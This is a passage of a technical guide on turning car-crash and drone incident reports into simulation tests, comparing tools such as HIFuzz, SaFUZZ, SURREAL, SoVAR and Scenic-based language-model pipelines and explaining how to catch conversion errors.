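The clusters depend on which fields the crash records include. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, clustered 2,380 NHTSA crash records with 31 fields each, including the manufacturer and the level of automation. One of the four resulting clusters consisted mainly of crashes involving driverless-type systems. The other three consisted mainly of crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance, much of it in Teslas. They then looked for rules linking fields within each cluster. One of the strongest was that if Zoox reported a crash on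 a dry road, the car was a Toyota. This rule reflects which cars Zoox was using, so it doesn't give a tester a scenario to simulate.

Numbering the categories can also distort the groups. Palit and colleagues replaced each category with a single number, which puts some car makes closer together than others for no real reason. Giving each category its own yes-or-no column avoids this. A tester looking for mechanisms should leave out the company, the make and the way the report arrived, and cluster on the vehicles' movements, the road and the narrative.

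Parashar and Fan used a similar method on their 235 crashes. They described each crash with yes-or-no columns for the type of road, the two vehicles' movements and the presence of a work zone, plus a numerical summary of the narrative. Nearly half of the crashes, 104, were of one type, with both vehicles going straight at an intersection and no work zone. Only nine involved work zones. The researchers grouped the crashes into 20 clusters and made one test for each. Three of the 20 tests involved work zones.

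The results support keeping such rare cases. Four of the 20 tests ended in a collision on the first run, and all four contained a work zone, including one that the language model had added by mistake. The driving program often hit the cones. It was a simple one supplied with the simulator, so the result is weak evidence about commercial cars. But a random sample of 20 from the 235 crashes would include, on average, fewer than one with a work zone, so a tester who chose that way could easily have missed the weakness.

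### Criteria for ranking

Severity should come first, because a failure that could kill someone deserves attention before one that scratches a bumper. It is better to score the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed than the recorded outcome, which depends partly on luck. Nobody was hurt in issue #271, but a slightly lower waypoint or a slower pilot could have led to a crash. Since the score is a judgement, two people should assign it separately.

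How often a type of incident happens per mile or per flight shows how many incidents a fix would prevent. Najm ranked crash scenarios for cars that warn each other by radio, using both frequency and severity. NHTSA's Avride document lists 16 crashes but no mileage, so an outsider can't calculate a crash rate from it.

Ranking by frequency alone can produce a narrow set of tests. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) started with 143 crashes between passenger cars in China and chose the most common type, the rear-end crash. Zhou then gave nearly every condition its most common value, which produced a straight, dry road in clear daylight, with no traffic signal and nothing blocking the view. Varying the two cars' speeds, the gap and the braking within that scene gave 60,480 tests. Yet 28% of the crashes happened at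 night and 31% on wet, flooded or icy roads. If the six conditions were independent, only about one crash in ten would have had all of them. The true share is probably higher, since dry roads and clear weather tend to occur together, but the scene may still describe a minority of the crashes.

It is harder to judge whether the software's choices mattered. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, NHTSA, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles. Among cars and other light vehicles, someone else struck the automated vehicle in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way and in 95% of backing crashes. Discarding all of these would risk losing crashes in which the software's choices mattered. In one sideswipe, a driverless car had stopped at the kerb on a one-lane street, at a spot the software had chosen, and a passenger opened the left rear door into a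 passing SUV. A useful check is whether a different decision by the software in the minute or so before impact could have prevented the crash or made it milder.

A novel incident, unlike those the team has already tested, is more likely to teach the developers something than another version of a familiar failure. The tester can roughly measure novelty by counting the states, road users or conditions in the incident that no existing test contains. Novelty shouldn't count for much on its own, since a freak event may be new but irrelevant.

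An incident may not be worth fuzzing if the test isn't feasible, however well it scores on other criteria. Chambers and colleagues report that the HIFuzz team had a takeoff bug that appeared in about one of every seven real takeoffs for several months, but never in the simulator. It would have scored very highly for frequency, but fuzzing it in that simulator would have wasted time. Such an incident belongs on a list for field tests or for improvements to the simulator.

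### A scoring example

Suppose a drone team has time to build tests for two incidents. The five incidents below and their scores are invented. Scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest reason to test. The last three columns show each incident's total score with equal weights, with severity counted three times, and with frequency counted three times.

| Invented incident | Severity | Frequency | Software's part | Novelty | Feasibility | Equal weights | Severity × 3 | Frequency × 3 |
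|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Radio drops out briefly and the drone abandons its search | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 17 | 25 |
| B. Pilot takes over with the throttle low and lands hard | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| C. Two drones flying home at the same height nearly collide | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 19 | 29 | 21 |
| D. A propeller breaks and the drone falls into a car park | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
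| E. A low battery triggers a landing on a busy footpath | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 24 | 20 |

With equal weights, the team would test the near-collision (C) and the hard landing (B). If severity counts three times as much, the footpath landing (E) replaces the hard landing, giving C and E. If frequency counts three times as much instead, the radio dropout (A) replaces the near-collision, giving A and B.

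Adding scores also lets a high score in one column offset a low one in another. When severity counts triple, the broken propeller comes within a point of the hard landing, even though the software had almost nothing to do with the propeller incident. Minimum scores prevent this. If the team requires at least 3 for both the software's part and feasibility, it drops the propeller incident before applying any weights.

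Reserving one of the two places for the most novel incident would ensure that the near-collision is tested. The team would then test A and C under the frequency weighting. It should set the weights and any reserved places before scoring, or it will be tempted to adjust them until its preferred incident is selected.

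## Turning a drone incident into a set of tests

The first of the two incidents in the HIFuzz study happened during a test flight in spring 2023. One corner of the planned route crossed the geofence, and the remote pilot had not set a response to a breach. When the drone breached the geofence, it switched to Stabilized mode, climbed rapidly and flew north, away from its route. It reached 734 feet (224 metres) above the ground, exceeding the legal limit of 400 feet. The flight log showed that the pilot had left the throttle just above neutral.

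Chambers and colleagues attribute four mistakes to the pilot: the missing geofence response, the wrong throttle position, losing track of where the drone was heading, and then reacting too late. But they call it "very shortsighted" to blame the operator, and the team's own procedure made the throttle mistake likely. By default, PX4 won't arm the motors (ready them to spin) unless the throttle is fully down. If a pilot takes over in flight with the throttle still down, the drone drops. The team therefore asked pilots to move the throttle to neutral during takeoff, often while supervising several drones. Pilots almost always remembered, but they frequently left the stick slightly off neutral.

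A small error has large effects in Stabilized mode because nothing holds the drone's height. According to PX4's *Manual/Stabilized Mode (Multicopter)*, the pilot's throttle goes directly to the part of the software that drives the motors. With default settings, a centred stick gives the throttle needed to hover, and the upper half of the stick covers everything from there to full power:

throttle = hover throttle + (1 − hover throttle) × stick

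Here the stick value runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at the top. Suppose a powerful drone hovers at 20% throttle and the pilot leaves the stick 5% of the way up from the centre. The motors receive 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24% throttle, a fifth more than the drone needs to hover. A weaker drone that hovers at 50% would receive 52.5%, only a twentieth more than it needs. If thrust rises in proportion to throttle, the same stick position gives the powerful drone four times the upward acceleration. A tester who rebuilds this incident should therefore check that the simulated drone hovers at about the same throttle as the real one.

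### Separating facts from suspected causes

The log shows the drone's path, flight mode and throttle position, but not which of these made the drone leave its route or why the mode changed. PX4's geofence can be set to take no action on a breach, and with that setting the fence alone should not have changed the mode. The pilot or the application software may have changed it, but the published account doesn't show whether either did. The team also suspected that wind had contributed.

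Facts that define the incident stay fixed in every test. The HIFuzz team kept one drone, one remote pilot and a short flight that crossed a geofence, with a takeoff, two waypoints and a return home. They varied anything that might have contributed to the incident. They even varied the throttle position, which the log had recorded, because a tester can learn how much it mattered only by trying other positions.

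| Variable | Values in the HIFuzz tests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flight mode | Altitude, Position, Offboard, Stabilized, Hold, Return, Land | 7 |
| Flight state | Before arming, arming, takeoff, flying, hovering, landing | 6 |
| Throttle | Maximum high, medium high, just above neutral, neutral, just below neutral, medium low, maximum low | 7 |
| Wind | Medium northerly, high northerly | 2 |
| Geofence | Off, or on with one of six responses and breach prediction on or off | 13 |
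| Pilot's action | Change mode, move throttle, cut the motors | 3 |
| Timing | Exact moment of each action | Not counted |

The throttle values are well chosen because they include the recorded position and a close value on either side. The wind values are weaker. They don't include calm air, so the tester can't find out whether the drone would have flown away without wind. The direction is also ambiguous. In a weather report, a northerly wind comes from the north and would push a drone south, but this drone flew north. If the team meant a wind blowing towards the north, the setting fits the incident. Writing "pushes the drone north" in the test file would avoid the confusion.

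Some suspected causes can't be set directly in a simulator. A program standing in for the pilot can't lose track of the drone, for example, but the tester can imitate a slow reaction by delaying the corrective command. Tests may also show that a suspected cause isn't necessary for the failure. In one later simulated flight, switching from Offboard to Stabilized mode made the drone climb to 377 metres with the geofence inactive, so a runaway climb doesn't require a geofence breach.

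### Rebuilding the count of 160,524

Chambers and colleagues put this space at "approximately 160,524" configurations but don't show the multiplication. Readers can reconstruct most of it from the values in the table, starting with the geofence. The six responses to a breach are none, a warning, hold, return, terminate and land. Breach prediction, which PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* labels experimental, triggers the fence when the drone's motion is about to cause a breach. The team allowed a response or a prediction only when the fence was on. That gives 6 × 2 = 12 settings with the fence on and one with it off, or 13 in total.

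7 modes × 6 states × 7 throttle positions × 2 winds × 13 geofence settings = 7,644

160,524 ÷ 7,644 = 21

The division is exact, and 13 is a prime unlikely to appear in the total by chance, so this part of the reconstruction is probably right. The remaining factor of 21 is unexplained. It could be the three pilot actions multiplied by seven target modes or seven throttle positions, but that would count the command to cut the motors seven times. Counting each distinct action once gives seven mode changes, seven throttle movements and one motor cut, and those 15 actions would make the total 114,660.

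Either total overstates the number of different flights. When the fence has no response, the flight should be the same with prediction on, with prediction off, or with no fence, unless the application software reacts to the breach. PX4 disables flight termination by default, so the two settings with that response may do nothing until the tester enables it. Some of the 42 pairs of mode and state, such as an unarmed drone in Land mode, seem unlikely to occur on this mission.

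The space also leaves out settings that could matter. PX4 lets the user choose how many position readings in a row must fall outside the fence before the software registers a breach. A higher number gives the drone more time to travel beyond the fence before the software responds. HIFuzz did not vary this setting, but a tester investigating late geofence responses would want to vary it.

### Test files and preconditions

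HIFuzz stores each concrete test in JSON, a text format that both people and programs can read. One example in the paper uses a simple waypoint mission and a 20-knot wind. It assigns three tasks to two people:

1. The remote pilot moves the throttle to +1 while the drone is taking off in Offboard mode.
2. The pilot switches to Stabilized mode while the drone is flying in Offboard mode.
3. A mission commander, who works at a computer, presses the return-to-launch button while the drone is flying in Stabilized mode.

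The mode and state attached to each task are its preconditions. In this example they also determine the order of the two people's tasks, since the commander can't act until the pilot has successfully switched to Stabilized.

If the drone ignores the pilot's mode switch, the commander's task never runs, and HIFuzz counts the test as invalid. But the ignored switch may be the fault the tester is looking for. Before discarding invalid tests, the tester should check which precondition failed and whether an earlier command should have satisfied it.

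The mission also has to take the drone into the situation under test. A test of behavior during a hover needs a flight plan that includes one, and a test of a geofence response needs a route that reaches the fence. The tester can easily check this by flying each mission once in simulation without injected commands and listing the pairs of mode and state that occur. If a pair is missing, the tester can change the mission, add a command that leads to that pair, or remove the pair from the space.

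In the second HIFuzz incident, the pilot took manual control by switching from automatic control to Stabilized mode with the throttle down. The drone oscillated as it tried to stabilise itself and landed hard. In this mode, a throttle stick near the bottom gives the motors very little power, so the error was the reverse of the one in the geofence incident. The tests keep the takeover fixed and vary the throttle position and whether the drone is arming, disarming or in the air.

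The first concrete test should use the values recorded in the incident. If the simulated drone then lands smoothly, the scenario or the simulator is missing something important, and the tester can look for it before running hundreds of variations. The team's written plan for this scenario has the pilot switch to Position mode, although the incident involved Stabilized. Position makes sense as a later test, since a pilot might also take over in that mode.

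### A SaFUZZ specification, line by line

SaFUZZ generates a family of tests from one specification, whereas each HIFuzz file describes a single test. The SaFUZZ specification below checks whether a pilot's mode changes work during autonomous flight. Plain words replace the code names.

| Line | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting flight modes | Offboard, Land | Who or what is steering when the test begins |
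| Starting application states | Takeoff, flying to a waypoint, hovering, landing, disarming | What the mission software is doing at that moment |
| Pilot's commands | Altitude, Position, Stabilized | The mode that the simulated pilot requests |
| Delay | Short (50–200 ms), medium (200–600 ms), long (600–1,200 ms) | The wait before the request |
| Throttle | Middle | Stick position |
| Geofence, wind, satellite trouble, compass interference | None | Surroundings and disturbances |
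| Mission | Flight plan A | The route that leads to the starting states |
| Constraints | Offboard only with takeoff, flying or hovering; Land only with landing or disarming | The pairs of mode and state that the program may use |

Two modes and five states make ten pairs, of which the constraints allow five. With three commands and three delay bands, the specification has 45 combinations. For their tests, Chambers and colleagues added a fourth command, a throttle movement, and a second throttle position, low, which raised the number to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120. They ran 3,600 tests, which would be an average of 30 per combination. Repeats of a combination vary because the program draws the exact delay at random from the chosen band.

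To test a switch to Position mode while the drone is hovering in Offboard mode, SaFUZZ sets up the simulated surroundings, starts the mission and waits until the drone first enters that state. After a timed delay, it sends the command. If the drone has moved on to its next waypoint by then, the command arrives in the wrong state and the test is invalid.

Delays can also be too short. The takeoff test described earlier used delays of up to ten seconds, and requests always worked after five. The longest delay in the specification above is 1.2 seconds, so tests limited to its bands could not have found when the problem ends. A tester can avoid this by timing each state in a normal flight and choosing delay bands that cover the state's full duration.

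SaFUZZ and HIFuzz both vary the moment of each action, but only SaFUZZ divides the delays into bands that testers can compare. SaFUZZ also adds disturbances such as poor satellite reception and compass interference. However, it injects only one pilot command per flight, so it would not generate the three-step sequence involving a pilot and a mission commander, which the HIFuzz format can express.

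The SaFUZZ team's own specifications would also have missed the 2023 incident. The one for geofences includes warning, return and land as responses but not the absence of a response, and it keeps the throttle in the middle and the air calm. A tester could cover the incident with a further specification that starts when the drone is flying to a waypoint in Offboard mode:

| Variable | Values | Number |
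|---|---|---|
| Geofence response | None, warning, return, land | 4 |
| Pilot's command | Altitude, Position, Stabilized, Offboard | 4 |
| Throttle | Just below neutral, neutral, just above neutral | 3 |
| Wind | Calm, pushing north, pushing south | 3 |
| Delay | Short, medium, long | 3 |

This makes 432 combinations. At SaFUZZ's rate of 80 seconds per test, running each once would take less than ten hours, and running each 20 times would take eight days. A single pass through the HIFuzz space would take 149 days at the same rate. The smaller space only covers trouble that began in one particular mode and state, so it would be a poor choice if the tester doubted that part of the record.

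### Recreating a flight from its log

Given a flight log, a program can search for the values that make a simulated flight match the real one. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) describes SURREAL, a tool that does this for obstacles. The log shows the path the drone took but may not include the size or position of whatever it avoided. SURREAL places a box in the simulator, flies the mission and compares the simulated path with the logged one. It then changes the box and tries again.

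The search adjusts one property at a time. For example, it moves the box four metres in each direction and keeps the better result. It doubles the step after repeated success in one direction and halves it if both directions make the match worse. The program runs each candidate five times and uses the average path because the simulator's results vary.

To compare paths, SURREAL uses dynamic time warping, which matches points along two paths even if one drone flew more slowly. If sᵢ is a point on one path and tⱼ a point on the other, the program calculates the smallest total distance D as it works along both:

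D(i, j) = d(sᵢ, tⱼ) + min{D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)}

The first term is the distance between the two points. The three values in braces are for the cases where the last step moved forward on the first path, the second path or both, and the program takes the smallest.

The researchers flew a real PX4 drone around a cargo container in an empty car park. They then started the search from two different positions of a three-metre box and repeated it ten times from each. The averages were:

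| | First starting position | Second starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Total path distance before the search | 383.5 | 116.1 |
| Total path distance after the search | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Largest gap between paths before | 6.87 m | 2.25 m |
| Largest gap between paths after | 1.14 m | 1.05 m |

The search reduced the total distance between the simulated and real paths by about 83% from the first starting position and 48% from the second. Repeated simulations of the same scene differed from one another by an average distance of 58.5, and the final paths were almost that close to the real flight, so the search had little room to improve. But the final boxes differed in size and position between repetitions, so a simulation can match the drone's path without reproducing the scene. Tests that depend on the obstacle's exact shape could therefore be based on an inaccurate scene.

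SURREAL's second stage looks for failures in variations of a given flight. Khatiri and colleagues added a second building-sized obstacle and let the program move it, favouring positions that brought the drone close to the obstacles. In all ten repetitions, the search found a scene in which the drone sometimes crashed. In the best scenes, about 25% of simulated flights ended in a crash, and 84% either crashed or came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The search needed an average of 37 candidate scenes to reach these results. Placing the obstacles even closer together made the flights safer because the drone then consistently went around both, so a tester who made the gap as narrow as possible would have missed the dangerous gap widths.

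However, this second experiment started from a flight designed in the simulator, not from the recreated car-park flight. The study shows that each stage works, but no real flight went through both. It also used only one type of drone and varied only obstacles during autonomous flight.

For the geofence incident, the program would also have to reproduce the pilot's commands. Khatiri and colleagues include such commands in their general method but didn't test them. They warn that replaying recorded commands often produces a different flight because the simulated drone has different weight, motors and sensors. With the stick just above neutral, a simulated drone might climb much faster or slower than the real one. A tester could adjust the simulated hover throttle and wind until the climb matches the log, then vary the other conditions.

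### Scenarios written by language models

Many incidents have a written account but no public log, so a tester might ask a language model to draft the scenario. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSimTest, a framework that uses language-model agents to automate the simulation testing of drones. It generates test scenarios and simulator configurations, and one of its agents analyses the results after the flight.

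The analysis agent writes a report on each simulated flight and lets developers explore the logs interactively. It is meant to help developers who lack the expertise to interpret hundreds of flight-controller parameters as they change over time. In their SaFUZZ paper, Chambers and colleagues argue that AutoSimTest lacks the structured failure analysis their tool provides.

The tester has to compare the scenario with the incident, whichever tool drafts it. If a language model left the throttle position out of a scenario based on the geofence incident, the scenario would look plausible but might never reproduce the climb.

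*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a more recent system that makes it easier to check a generated scenario against real events. The user chooses a bad outcome and, if needed, the operating conditions. A language model then proposes contributing factors and writes a narrative. The system links each scenario to the most similar ASRS reports and scores its plausibility by how often its factors have occurred together.

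The links would let a tester check the original reports for details the model left out or invented. The plausibility score needs more care, because an unreported combination will tend to score low even if it is dangerous. The researchers measured realism partly with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of factors two reports share by the number that appear in either. If a generated scenario and a real report each have five factors and share four, the similarity is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A scenario could reach that score and still lack the one factor that caused the accident. The system outputs a list of factors and a narrative for safety analysts, so a drone tester would still have to choose the flight modes, stick positions and delays.

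## Turning a crash report into a driving simulation

Public reports of car crashes rarely come with anything like a flight log. The tester has some text and perhaps a sketch, and must use them to build a scene in which two vehicles reach the same spot at the same moment. Since 2019, researchers have written several pipelines (programs that run several steps in a row) to do this automatically. These now extract the weather and the type of road with few mistakes, but they are less reliable on movements and timing, which determine whether a crash happens.

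### From text to paths that meet

A pipeline usually starts by having a language model fill in a fixed form. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a form with ten fields. Six describe the weather, the lighting, the number of lanes, the speed limit, the type of location and the type of crash. The other four cover the number of road users and each one's direction, starting lane and actions, such as "turn left".

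The scene then needs a map. The pipeline can look for a similar road in a map the simulator already has, as SoVAR does, or build a map of the actual site. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) took coordinates from US records of fatal crashes and downloaded the roads from OpenStreetMap, a free online map.

Next come the paths. SoVAR passes the form and the map to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions. Two of the conditions produce the crash:

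final position of A = final position of B, inside the collision area

travel time of A = travel time of B

In Guo and colleagues' published example, each vehicle also keeps a constant speed no higher than the limit. This simplifies the search, but a solver with that rule could not reproduce the speeding SUV in the Scottsdale crash. Real drivers also tend to slow down once they notice the danger. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, a generator that adds this response and compares reaction times and braking with those in real crashes.

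Suppose a tester has the following narrative, invented for illustration:

> At dusk in light rain, a car was travelling north at about 35 mph on a four-lane road. At a junction with traffic lights, a southbound van turned left across its path. The car did not brake, and its front hit the van's right side.

The tester can split it into values from the report and values to assume.

| Variable | From the report | Assumed by the tester |
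|---|---|---|
| Road | Four lanes, junction with traffic lights | Lanes 3.0–3.7 m wide, flat and straight |
| Car | Northbound, about 35 mph | Speed range of 30–40 mph; inner or outer lane |
| Van | Southbound, turning left | Turning speed of 10–20 mph |
| Start of the turn | Nothing | Car 20–60 m from the point of impact, depending on both speeds |
| Signal | Lights present | Green for both, or changing to yellow |
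| Surroundings | Dusk, light rain | Tyre grip, position of the sun, other traffic |
| Impact | Front of car, right side of van | Nothing; the tester keeps this to check the result |

The van's speed matters most. If the van travels 15 metres from the start of its turn to the point of impact, and the car holds 35 mph, the two meet only in these combinations:

| Van's turning speed | Time to the point of impact | Car's distance when the turn starts |
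|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.4 s | 52 m |
| 15 mph | 2.2 s | 35 m |
| 20 mph | 1.7 s | 26 m |

An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road needs about 32 metres to stop from 35 mph. It would stop in time in the first two cases but not in the third, although slowing down might still give the van time to clear the lane. Whether the crash looks avoidable can therefore depend on the tester's guess about the van.

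### Scenario languages and the vehicle under test

The pipeline has to write the scene in a form a simulator can run, and most recent pipelines use one of two languages. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a language of the same name, in which one program describes a family of scenes. The tester can limit the van's speed to between 10 and 20 mph and require it to start in a left-turn lane, and the program then draws as many scenes as the tester wants. In the terms introduced earlier, the Scenic program is a logical scenario and each draw is a concrete test.

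OpenSCENARIO is an industry standard based on XML, a structured text format. A file lists the vehicles and other objects, points to a separate road map, and contains a "storyboard" of actions and the conditions that trigger them. Several commercial simulators can run these files, as can CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that appears in most of this research. This gives testers who may change simulators later a good reason to choose OpenSCENARIO.

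As with drone incidents, the first run should replay the original event, with every vehicle on its scripted path. The tester then lets the driving software control one vehicle, giving it a starting point and a destination but no path. SoVAR does this for each road user in turn while the others follow their scripts.

The handover can easily spoil the timing. If the software drives at 30 mph instead of 35, the van may clear the junction before the car arrives. To prevent this, the storyboard can start the van's turn when the car is 2.2 seconds from the point of impact, instead of at a fixed time.

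### From AC3R to language models

AC3R (Gambi, Huynh and Fraser, 2019) was an early pipeline for turning police reports into simulations. It extracted facts with older language-processing tools and drew the vehicles' paths with fixed rules. CRISCE, a later tool from Gambi's group, worked from accident sketches but depended on image quality and manual preparation.

Guo and colleagues compared AC3R with SoVAR, which uses the language model GPT-4, on 150 reports from NHTSA's survey of human drivers' crashes. SoVAR extracted the vehicles' actions correctly in 76% of cases and AC3R in 44%. SoVAR extracted the type of crash correctly in 91% of cases and AC3R in 12%. SoVAR's results still need a lot of correction, since only about a third of the reports would have every field right if mistakes in its ten fields were independent.

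Guo and colleagues then tried to recreate crashes on a simulated map of San Francisco. SoVAR succeeded in about 83% of attempts, with rates ranging from 93% at ordinary intersections to 73% at T-junctions. These rates apply only when the actions have been extracted correctly, so the success rate from raw text would be lower. AC3R recreated none of the crashes because it couldn't adapt its paths to roads of a different length or width.

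Apollo crashed 25 times in scenes recreated from 200 crash reports, compared with four times when the other vehicles followed random but reasonable paths. In some of these crashes, Apollo turned without giving way or failed to slow for a vehicle pulling out of a parking area. But the researchers sent Apollo the true positions of other vehicles instead of simulated sensor data, so the tests could not reveal perception errors. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* criticises such simplifications because a car that notices a hazard late has less time to brake.

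ScenicNL (Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) uses a chain of language-model prompts to turn a crash report into a Scenic program, and sends any error messages back to the model for correction. The program can represent details missing from the report as ranges of values. LeGEND (2024) adds an intermediate step in which one model lists the events in order and another converts the list into a formal scenario. A person can read the list and spot events in the wrong order before any code is generated.

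### Results from 2025 and 2026

Txt2Sce, the pipeline that reduced 387 California reports to 33 seeds, uses the language model DeepSeek and writes OpenSCENARIO files. Ji and colleagues found that the model correctly identified the number and type of road users about 97% of the time, but their positions only 88% of the time and their sequences of actions 90% of the time. People corrected these errors before the pipeline built the scenes. All 33 scenes ran in CARLA, and 31 matched their reports. In the other two, the vehicles' timing was off.

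The pipeline then varied the weather, speeds, vehicle types and other parts of the scenes, producing 4,373 files. After removing many similar ones, the researchers ran 1,832 with Autoware and counted 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Nearly two thirds were rough steering or braking, and 179 were collisions. The researchers compared related scenes and traced some behaviours to faults in the code. In one case, the route planner produced several paths with mismatched identifiers, and the car never set off. In another, the control software started before it received the destination and then waited forever. Both faults are real, but neither has much to do with the crashes in the reports, so the total of 1,788 is a poor measure of how well incident reports lead testers to crash-related faults.

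Sketches can supply positions that the text of a crash report leaves out. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses both text and sketches for crashes from CIREN, the NHTSA collection with diagrams. In one case, a driver fell asleep on a two-lane road, drifted over the centre line and hit an oncoming car. The language model GPT-4o mini takes the summary, the sketch and the relevant traffic rules as input, then picks from fixed categories such as "straight", "go forward" and "opposite direction". A template turns these choices into a Scenic program.

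In all 50 cases, the model's choices for weather, time of day and road layout matched a version written by hand. Its choices matched 97% of the time for the vehicles and 98% for the traffic rules broken. The errors came mostly from ambiguous arrows in sketches and from legal wording that was hard to formalise.

Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 variations of each scenario and ran scenes in CARLA with Autoware. The runs reproduced the violations in the original reports, such as crossing into the opposite lane or running a red light, but it is less clear how much they reveal about Autoware. In one case, the original vehicle's brakes had failed, and the simulation forced the vehicle into the junction, which recreated the crash but didn't test whether Autoware would have stopped.

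Parashar and Fan adapted crashes more freely in the study that produced 20 tests from 235 NHTSA records. They ran the tests in the MetaDrive simulator. They used the language model GPT-5.2 first to rewrite each narrative to suit the simulator, then to turn it into values such as speeds and gaps, and finally to adjust those values to bring the vehicles closer together. Seventeen of the 20 scenes had the intended road type, vehicle movements and work-zone setting.

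*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of whether a language model can write a working scene without human repairs. It collects 123 descriptions, 47 from NHTSA crash material and most of the others from United Nations vehicle regulations. Its pipeline writes a Scenic program one part at a time and shows the model similar pieces of existing code. With Gemini 3 Flash, 94 of the 123 programs (76%) ran in CARLA. None ran without the examples and guidance. With two earlier methods using the same model, 30% and 16% of programs ran.

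Gao and colleagues then had people compare each running scene with its description. Roads scored 91% and weather and lighting 96%, but moving objects scored only 58%. The average across all parts was 76%. Multiplying by the share that ran gives the overall accuracy:

0.764 × 0.761 = 0.58

By contrast, *ScenicRules* (2026) reports that an older Gemini model needed about 30 seconds per program and that people usually had to make only minor corrections. The two results are compatible, because a small mistake that stops a program from running can take a person only a minute to fix. A team that needs 30 scenes can make these corrections by hand, but one that needs thousands will probably have to rely on automatic checks.

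Salsabil and Elbaum tracked how many reports they lost over the whole process. They began with 100 randomly chosen reports and lost 35 while building maps. Seventeen of these involved roads at different heights, such as overpasses, which their map converter flattens. Ten had incomplete information and eight had inconsistent locations. Another 13 led to scenes that failed to reproduce a collision, leaving 52.

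| Study | Source material | Simulator | Driving software | Result of the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 33 California reports | CARLA | Autoware | 31 matched, after manual corrections |
| Safa and colleagues | CIREN summaries and sketches | CARLA | Autoware | 97–100% agreement with a hand-written version |
| Parashar and Fan | 20 groups of NHTSA records | MetaDrive | Simple built-in program | 17 matched on road, movements and work zone |
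| Gao and colleagues | 123 descriptions, 47 from NHTSA | CARLA | None | 94 ran; 58% overall accuracy |
| Salsabil and Elbaum | 100 fatal crash reports | CARLA | None | 52 passed all checks |

The percentages aren't comparable because Safa and colleagues scored the form that the language model filled in, while Gao and colleagues scored the finished scene and counted programs that failed to run.

### Conversion errors and how to catch them

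Language models can invent details. One group of records in Parashar and Fan's study had no useful description of the crash, so the model made one up, in which a driver ran a red light, accelerated and then braked hard. The researchers regarded this as a benefit because they wanted plausible tests. Such a scene may well be worth running, but the tester can't claim that it came from an incident. In two other groups, the model's narrative contradicted the record. For example, both vehicles turned left in the record, but the automated one went straight in the narrative.

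The tester can catch invented details by storing the supporting words or part of the sketch from the report beside each value, and marking any value without support as assumed. Safa and colleagues have the model check its own draft in this way, but a second reader who hasn't seen the draft is less likely to repeat its mistakes.

Default values need the same marking. When a report omits a car's speed, Txt2Sce uses 6 metres per second (13 mph) and Safa and colleagues use 10 (22 mph). A car at the higher speed has nearly three times the kinetic energy, so the same report could become a mild crash in one pipeline and a serious one in the other. Guo and colleagues assume that details missing from a report were not crucial to the crash, but the missing speed of the Scottsdale SUV is a clear counterexample. Txt2Sce is stricter about movements and does not build a scene if the report lacks a vehicle's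 actions or position.

Wrong geometry is easier to see. Guo and colleagues give the example of a left turn copied onto a road twice as wide, where the same path leaves the car on the wrong side. Geometry errors can show up as a vehicle crossing a line that it didn't cross in the report, or as a crash point that isn't on a road. Salsabil and Elbaum check that the crash point is on a road, and compare the distances between five points on the original map with those on the converted one. Using the real site doesn't remove every difference, because they had to merge lanes to make wrong-way driving possible in CARLA. Anyone adding driving software should check that it still reads the lane directions correctly.

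A scene can also run perfectly and show a different crash. This was SoVAR's most common failure: 14% of its attempts produced the wrong type of collision, out of 17% that failed for any reason. Watching a few runs may not reveal it, since two cars do collide. Salsabil and Elbaum use three numerical checks:

- The simulated crash is within 5 metres of the reported location.
- Each vehicle's point of impact is within two hours of the reported one on a clock face, where 12 is the front and 6 is the rear.
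- Each vehicle goes straight, turns left or turns right as reported.

An allowance of two hours on a clock face is 60 degrees, so a blow to the front right corner could pass as a head-on impact. That makes sense for crashes where a last-second swerve went unrecorded, but a tester with a good sketch could allow only one hour. None of the three checks covers speed or the order of events, so the tester has to compare those separately.

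The most misleading error appears after the handover, when the driving software behaves differently from the original driver and the conflict never occurs, so the run ends without a collision and looks like a success. In the invented red-light scene, the vehicles were supposed to collide, but they stayed at least 23 metres apart in the first simulation and at least 5 metres apart after the model adjusted it. Parashar and Fan acknowledge that a fixed driving program gives them little control over the automated car's movements.

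To catch this error, the tester can calculate at each moment whether the two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. If they were never on course to collide, the test is invalid, and the tester can adjust the other vehicle's timing and run it again. But if the conflict disappeared because the software slowed down early for a busy junction, that is good driving and worth recording separately.

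### Reconstruction and fuzzing

Reconstruction tests whether a particular system would have avoided a particular crash. In the best-known example, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo requested records of every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, an area where Waymo's driverless taxis operated. They kept 72 crashes that involved a passenger vehicle and had a usable map, and worked out how the vehicles had moved before impact.

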